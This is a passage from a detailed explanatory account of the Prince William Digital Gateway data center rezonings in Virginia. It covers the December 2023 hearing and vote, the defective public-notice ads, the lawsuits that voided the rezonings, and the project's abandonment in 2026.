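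Wheeler's charge was partly true. Heritage Hunt residents had organized to protect their own community, and about 4,000 homes stood within roughly a mile of the site. But many speakers in favor were landowners who stood to receive around $1 million an acre, so both sides had local interests. The opposition was also wider than Wheeler suggested. Kathy Kulick of the HOA Roundtable, an association of homeowners' groups, told the Board in 2022 that the Roundtable represented more than 50 communities in the region. The Alliance had the best answer to the charge, because its main concern was the reservoir, which supplies the eastern part of the county.

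### The 2023 elections

The Board's membership changed between the two votes. Candland resigned after the first one, and by April 2023 Bob Weir, a Republican who opposed the project, held the Gainesville seat. Gainesville had not voted in 2022 but now had a reliable vote against the project. Opponents also kept protesting. That month, a group demonstrated outside an open house that Compass held at a middle school, according to InsideNoVa's *Digital Gateway data center opposition escalates in Prince William County* (2023).

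On June 20, 2023, Wheeler lost the Democratic primary for chair to Deshundra Jefferson, a first-time candidate who campaigned against the spread of data centers. GlobeSt reported that Wheeler's support for large data center projects was the central issue. Lawson won the Republican primary, so the next chair would be a critic whichever party won. Jefferson won in November and was due to take over in January.

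The Alliance does not appear to have taken part in these elections. Federal tax law bars 501(c)(3) charities such as the Alliance from supporting or opposing candidates. The shared campaign page on its website includes appeals to donate, contact elected officials and sign up for a newsletter, but no voting advice. The residents the Alliance had helped to brief were freer to act. Members of the Heritage Hunt group collected signatures to recall Candland and said their work had created the conditions for a strong challenger to Wheeler. The Alliance may have influenced the elections indirectly by helping to make data centers an issue, but the Coalition, the press and the noise from existing data centers also helped to make them one.

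After November, opponents accused Wheeler and her colleagues of rushing the rezonings through before Jefferson arrived. The American Battlefield Trust later called the Board a "lame duck", a term for officials still in office after losing an election or deciding to leave. The term fits Wheeler better than the Board as a whole, since the Democrats kept their majority. But if Jefferson had replaced Wheeler before the December vote and the other votes had stayed the same, the rezonings would have failed 4-3 instead of passing 4-3.

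The companies said they had deadlines to meet. They had also been working on their applications since 2022, so the election was not the only reason for the timing. The pace was still unusually fast for the planning office. Chris Perez, lead planner on two of the rezonings, told the Board he had seen Dunkin' Donuts shops take longer.

### The December 2023 hearing

The planning staff, who had supported the plan amendment, opposed the rezonings. They said the companies had not shown where the buildings or electrical equipment would go, so the county would find it hard to enforce the design. The companies replied that they needed flexibility over a long construction period. The Planning Commission also recommended denial, after a meeting of more than 20 hours on November 8 and 9. The companies revised their applications later that month, and staff published their analysis of the new version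 on December 7, five days before the Board's hearing.

The rezonings also fell short of the plan's target of 30% natural open space. The three applications offered between 15.9% and 21.8%, according to a letter from 33 organizations that the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks (2023) published on December 11. The groups also objected to the building heights of 70 to 100 feet. Compass Datacenters (2023) submitted revised proffers the same day, and the height limits the Board eventually approved were 10 to 15 feet lower than those in the letter.

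On the morning of December 12, before a long day of presentations, the United Tribes of the Shenandoah and local faith leaders held a prayer vigil outside the county building. The Alliance posted the organizers' press release, *A Call for Conscientious Consideration* (2023), but did not host the vigil. The organizers wanted to draw attention to the area's Native American and African American history, which they said the county had neglected.

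The Board first met privately with its lawyers about a likely lawsuit. Weir then moved to postpone the hearing because the county had advertised it incorrectly, but the motion failed 5-3, according to Raphael's opinion for the Court of Appeals. The companies and staff presented for six hours, and more than 17 hours of public comment followed.

More supporters turned out than in early 2022. Bristow Beat counted about 150 speakers for the project and 110 against. The outlet had criticized the project, which makes its count more believable. But speakers are a poor sample of public opinion, and people with land or construction jobs at stake had a strong reason to stay up all night. Weir said that hundreds of Gainesville residents had written to him in favor of the project and thousands against it.

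### The Alliance's testimony

The Alliance's speaker acknowledged that many supervisors had already made up their minds and that the tax revenue was attractive. But the speaker argued that the rezonings were "not inevitable", even though the Board had amended the plan. The Alliance published these comments next to *PWDG falls short of the CPA and Zoning Ordinance*, its joint legal letter with two regional groups.

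The point was legally sound, because amending the plan had not rezoned any land. Supporters of the amendment had said the same in 2022, when they said they could still turn down a poor application. Now the county's planners told them that the applications did not meet the plan.

The speaker cited Fairfax County as an example. It had "downzoned" 41,000 acres to protect the Occoquan Reservoir, and the courts upheld the decision. Downzoning reduces what owners are already allowed to build, so Fairfax had changed the law on those parcels, not just its plan for them. Prince William was in an easier position because the land along Pageland Lane was still zoned for farming, and the Board could protect it by leaving the zoning alone. If a county could lawfully take away building rights to protect drinking water, it could presumably refuse to grant new ones for the same reason.

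The example showed that the Board could realistically refuse, though it did not oblige the Board to do so. The speaker, a resident of the county's eastern end, also mentioned relying on that water, which directly answered the claim that only people near Pageland Lane objected.

### The final motions

In the early hours of December 13, while residents were still speaking, the companies submitted another set of proffers, adding language on renewable energy, the placement of power lines, and archaeological work to find the extent of a cemetery. Company representatives said the changes responded to requests from supervisors and the public. Staff told Lawson that they had not been able to review the changes thoroughly. Weir, who said he had been awake for 29 and a half hours, objected to having to read and decide on legal language in that state.

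The supervisors' reasons had changed little since 2022. Wheeler now put the investment at $40 billion and argued that if Prince William refused, another county would take the project and Prince William might get the power lines anyway. Angry cited the tax base and thought the remote location was suitable. Bailey praised the plans to preserve African American and Native American history. Among the opponents, Weir said that the buildings were too crowded together and that his colleagues were not holding the companies to the county's standards. Lawson said the companies' pictures were not backed by binding promises, and Vega thought the Board was setting a dangerous precedent.

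Boddye was undecided. He said the applications had many inconsistencies and too few enforceable promises, and he was particularly worried about the southern campus, the closest to the battlefield. He voted with the three Republicans for Weir's motion to deny all three rezonings, which failed on a 4-4 tie. (Bristow Beat reports that the tied vote was on sending the project back to the Planning Commission, but the court and InsideNoVa's *Prince William supervisors approve PW Digital Gateway* record it as a vote on denial.) Boddye then proposed approving only the northern and middle campuses, but nobody seconded the proposal.

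| Supervisor and district | Party | Plan amendment, 2022 | Postpone, 2023 | Deny, 2023 | Approve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Wheeler, chair | D | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Victor Angry, Neabsco | D | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Andrea Bailey, Potomac | D | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Margaret Franklin, Woodbridge | D | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Kenny Boddye, Occoquan | D | Yes | No | Yes | Abstained |
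| Jeanine Lawson, Brentsville | R | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yesli Vega, Coles | R | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gainesville: Pete Candland (2022), Bob Weir (2023) | R | Recused | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | | 5-2 | 3-5 | 4-4 | 4-3 |

A second no from Boddye would have produced another tie and stopped the approval. Instead he asked QTS to make the southern campus less dense, and its lawyer agreed to lower the floor area ratio (total floor space divided by land area) from 0.32 to 0.25. On 342 acres, that removed about 1 million square feet, less than 5% of the whole project. Boddye abstained, and Angry's motion to approve all three rezonings passed 4-3. By then it was early afternoon on December 13, and the meeting had lasted 27 hours.

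## The public-notice error, the lawsuits and the end of the project

### The letter of December 11

The day before the Board's hearing on the rezonings, the Alliance, the Southern Environmental Law Center and the Piedmont Environmental Council told the supervisors that they could not lawfully vote yet. Their letter, *PWDG falls short of the CPA and Zoning Ordinance*, first raised the newspaper ads for the hearing. State and county law required two ads at least six days apart, but the groups noted that the county had run its ads on December 2 and 5. They asked the Board to postpone the hearing and advertise it again.

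The groups also listed faults in the applications. County law required each zoning plan to show where every building would stand, unless the developer asked for a waiver. Staff had repeatedly told the companies this, but as of December 7 none had asked for one. Developers also had to promise "strict accordance" with their proffers. QTS had offered only "substantial conformance" and Compass "accordance", which the groups thought would make the promises harder to enforce.

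They had a similar complaint about open space. The plan called for natural open space, which has to stay undisturbed forever, but the companies offered 30% "protected open space", which can include already disturbed land. The county could check the total only when the development was complete, and a developer could put off the check for years by saying it might still build more. The groups also objected that QTS would let the county comment on its stormwater plan but not reject it, and that Compass wanted the final say over where to rebury any human remains if the experts and relatives could not agree.

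A lawyer for another group of landowners sent the Board a separate warning dated the same day. According to Raphael's opinion for the Court of Appeals, the lawyer threatened to sue if the Board did not postpone the hearing.

The county may already have known about the problem the letters raised. Mac Haddow, president of the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, which represents 254 homes near the site, said he had obtained a November 30 email from the county attorney. He said the attorney acknowledged the error, recommended a new hearing, and wrote that the developers were "willing to accept the risk" of a lawsuit, according to Potomac Local News' *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input*. The Board still voted down Bob Weir's motion to postpone.

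### How the ads went wrong

The county had planned to run the ads in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5, which would have met the deadlines. On November 20, the Board's clerk emailed the newspaper the ad and the dates. The Post replied that the ad would cost $7,509.48 and would not run until she scheduled and submitted it. Two minutes later, it emailed again to ask her to confirm by 3 p.m. the next day. She did not reply in time, and no ad appeared on November 28. The county kept the hearing date and ran three ads in December.

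| Ad | Days after the December 2 ad | Days before the hearing | Draft ordinances available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2 | | 10 | No |
| December 5 | 3 (law required 6) | 7 | No |
| December 9 | 7 | 3 (law required 5) | Yes |

The five-day rule came only from the county's zoning ordinance. The state had dropped its own version earlier in 2023, but the county did not update its ordinance until November 2024.

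For a hearing on December 12, the second ad had to run by December 7, so the first had to run by December 1. The county missed that date by one day. The ads would have failed even if they had run on time, because they also had to say where people could read the proposed ordinances, and the clerk's office they listed did not receive the drafts until December 7. Kara Klaas took the ad to the office on December 4 and asked to see the documents, but the clerk and her deputy told her to wait until the 7th.

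The missing drafts were probably a bigger problem for residents than the spacing of the ads. About 260 people spoke at the hearing, so many residents knew about it, but they had only five days to read ordinances that would allow 22 million square feet of building. The letter from the Alliance and its partners did not raise this problem. Nor did it mention the December 9 ad, though a footnote quoted the five-day rule that made the ad too late.

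The Board could have advertised the hearing again and still voted before Ann Wheeler's term as chair ended that month. With the drafts ready on December 7, ads that day and on December 13 would have allowed a vote between December 18 and 21. If the Board had waited until its December 12 meeting to postpone, the new hearing would have fallen around Christmas, which would have been inconvenient but would have removed the defect that later undid the rezonings.

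### The lawsuits

Virginia gives opponents 30 days to sue over a notice error, and two groups did so in January 2024. The American Battlefield Trust and nine citizens filed one suit, which the courts called *Burke* after one of the plaintiffs. The Oak Valley association and 11 other landowners filed the other.

The Alliance was not a plaintiff in either lawsuit, and it did not join the friend-of-the-court brief that six groups filed for Oak Valley on appeal. It might have had trouble suing, because Virginia requires people who challenge a rezoning of someone else's land to own or occupy property close to it and to face a harm that the general public does not. The Alliance's main concern was drinking water for people across the region, which does not fit that test well.

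*Burke* failed at first, when Judge Tracy Hudson dismissed the suit on October 31, 2024. He agreed that the ads had broken both timing rules, but a state law protects counties when a newspaper fails to publish an ad, and he concluded from the documents that the Post was to blame.

Residents also lost an older case, in which most of the Oak Valley plaintiffs had challenged the 2022 plan amendment. They argued that supervisors had a duty to "listen to and consider" what people said at the all-night hearing before that vote. On July 22, 2025, the Court of Appeals ruled that state law imposed no such duty. Haddow complained that this made a public hearing "a box to check". In December 2025, the Virginia Supreme Court refused to take the case.

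The Oak Valley suit over the rezonings succeeded at trial. Judge Kimberly Irving decided that the documents alone could not settle who was at fault for the missing ad, and she heard five days of evidence in June 2025. Three Post employees testified that they would not publish an ad unless the customer had confirmed it. The Post had declined the clerk's request to sign a statement accepting responsibility. In August, Irving ruled that the defects were "solely caused by the County", according to InsideNoVa's *Judge voids Digital Gateway rezoning in Prince William County*. She declared all three rezonings void ab initio, meaning they had never had legal effect.

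On March 31, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Court of Appeals unanimously upheld her judgment and reversed the dismissal of *Burke*.

The panel was stricter than Irving about who could sue. Irving had treated the Digital Gateway as a single site, but Raphael wrote that each rezoning needed a challenger who lived near it. Seven plaintiffs qualified for the Compass rezoning. Only Jose Medina, who kept polo horses about 1,300 feet away, qualified for QTS's northern campus, and only Stephanie Chartrand, 986 feet away, qualified for the southern one. The companies said their noise caps of 55 to 60 decibels would protect the neighbors, but their own presentation to the Board listed the noise level in woodland as about 15 decibels.

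### Why the county's defenses failed

The county's best defense was that its opponents knew about the hearing, and Chartrand had spoken at it. Under state law, people who know about a hearing or take an active part in it cannot later complain that they did not receive "written notice". Irving thought this rule also covered newspaper ads. She ruled for Oak Valley only because three plaintiffs had not known about the hearing, and none of them lived near the southern campus. If the panel had accepted her reading, Chartrand could not have challenged the southern rezoning, and the campus closest to the battlefield would have kept its approval in the Oak Valley case.

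Raphael disagreed with Irving on this point. The legislature had added the exception in 1993, and its wording covered only the letters that counties must send to affected landowners and their neighbors. The ads are a separate requirement that protects the whole public. If knowing about a hearing were enough, he argued, a county could skip the ads and still defeat any opponent who had heard about it. The county cited two earlier cases, but the court had not considered in either case whether newspaper ads were defective.

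The attempt to blame the Post was weaker. The law protects a county that has made a "correct and timely" request, but the clerk had not confirmed hers. The companies argued that fault did not matter. The panel read the law as covering only newspapers' mistakes and deferred to Irving's finding that the county had made this one.

The county also argued that the December 9 ad should count as the second one, since it would be absurd to penalize a county for advertising more than it had to. Raphael thought this argument had some force, but the ad still ran only three days before the hearing. The county replied that the new state law had overridden the county's five-day rule. Raphael answered that the county could have obeyed both, as its original schedule would have done.

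As for the missing drafts, the county said the companies' applications had been available online and at the planning office. But the law required the county to make the proposed ordinances available, and the ads had sent people to a different office. The companies' lawyer also argued, for the first time at the appeal hearing, that a one-year limit on rezoning decisions had prevented a postponement. The panel said it was too late to raise this argument and that the one-year period had restarted anyway when the companies revised their applications in November 2023.

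Raphael acknowledged that strict deadlines can undo months of work because of a single day. He said the legislature had chosen those deadlines, and that the panel was not taking sides on data centers. The panel did not rule on the battlefield, the reservoir or the other faults that the Alliance and its partners had listed in their letter.

### The county and the companies withdraw

On April 14, 2026, after a closed session, all eight supervisors voted to stop defending the rezonings. They included Victor Angry and Andrea Bailey, who had voted for the rezonings in 2023. The county had spent $1.72 million on the litigation, according to The Washington Times (2026).

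Compass dropped out the same month. Its president said "recent legal actions and compounding regulatory hurdles" had left no viable way forward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world's largest data center campus*. QTS alone appealed to the Virginia Supreme Court. Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026) reports that QTS withdrew the appeal on July 2 and ended the project, saying only that it had decided "after careful consideration". The Supreme Court therefore never reviewed the panel's reasoning, which remains a precedent for other notice disputes in Virginia.

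The project's end disappointed many local landowners. The companies had signed sale agreements with nearly 100 of them, according to WTOP's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). Mary Ann Ghadban had agreed to sell her land to QTS if the Board approved the rezoning. She and other owners sued the company in federal court. The judge paused the case until the Virginia Supreme Court resolved the appeal and asked for a status report by October 30, 2026, according to Potomac Local News' *Pageland Lane Suit Against QTS Developer Paused* (2026). QTS's withdrawal removed the reason for the pause. The case may depend on whether an approval later voided by a court still counts under the contracts.

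### The plan amendment and Quantico Ridge

Residents lost the lawsuits that directly challenged the 2022 plan amendment, and the panel that voided the rezonings left the amendment in place, as All Virginia News noted in November 2026. The land along Pageland Lane has gone back to its earlier zoning, mostly for farming, but the county's plan still recommends data centers there. Another developer could apply for a rezoning and argue that it fits the plan. The Board could refuse, and could also amend the plan to remove the corridor.

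The Alliance has since opposed a plan amendment for Quantico Ridge, a data center proposal next to Prince William Forest Park, in another part of the county. Ashley Studholme and the leaders of 14 other organizations, including Elena Schlossberg of the Coalition, signed a letter that the Coalition to Protect America's National Parks published. The groups described the proposal as a revival of Potomac Technology Park, which many of them had opposed in 2021. The letter is undated, but it cites visitor numbers for 2025 and the proposal has a 2026 case number, so the groups must have written it in 2026.

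They asked the Board to reject the amendment at the first step and called it a "chance for a do-over". In a separate comment, the Alliance told officials to "read the room", according to Potomac Local News' *Developers Pitch Data Centers Near Forest Park*. The developer had the 160-acre proposal taken off the Board's agenda in May 2026, according to WTOP's *Quantico Ridge data center campus near Prince William Forest Park shelved* (2026), but could still bring it back.

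### Why the project failed

Tom's Hardware attributed the project's end to a "newspaper notice technicality". The courts voided the rezonings solely because of the notice error, and the rezonings might well have stood without it. But the county could have advertised properly, held another hearing and voted again after the ruling, so the error does not explain why the companies gave up instead of seeking a new vote.

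Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which supported Oak Valley in court, told Northern Virginia Magazine that public opposition was "ultimately what killed the project". She said that voters had removed the project's supporters and that the new Board would not have approved it again. She overstated the turnover, since Angry and Bailey kept their seats. The new Board also defended the rezonings for more than two years and appealed Irving's ruling, so the change in membership did not stop the project by itself.

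Her prediction about a new vote is still plausible. The rezonings passed by a single vote, and the Board has since become much more skeptical of data centers. On July 7, 2026, five days after QTS withdrew, the Board rejected a plan amendment for a 1,940-acre data center site north of the Digital Gateway (Williams, 2026, *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*). In September it voted unanimously to end automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

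Politics may also explain why the county did not fix the error when it had the chance. The unanswered email was an ordinary office mistake, but the Board chose to go ahead after hearing about it. The approaching change of chair gave supporters a reason not to wait, and Raphael thought it unclear whether the rezonings would have passed later.

In *Doomed from the start*, Lifton (2026) argues instead that the companies picked a bad site. She works for GatherGov, which tracks local government meetings and advises developers to do the same. She blames a shortage of power, a county already full of data centers, and a state formula that reduces school funding as local property wealth rises. These were real obstacles, but the article has errors, including the wrong surname for the current chair and an investment figure in the tens of millions of dollars rather than billions.

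The site was probably not hopeless from the start, since two experienced companies pursued it for years and QTS kept fighting after the county and Compass had stopped. But because it was beside a battlefield and established neighborhoods, the companies faced opponents who could pay for lawyers and lived close enough to sue.
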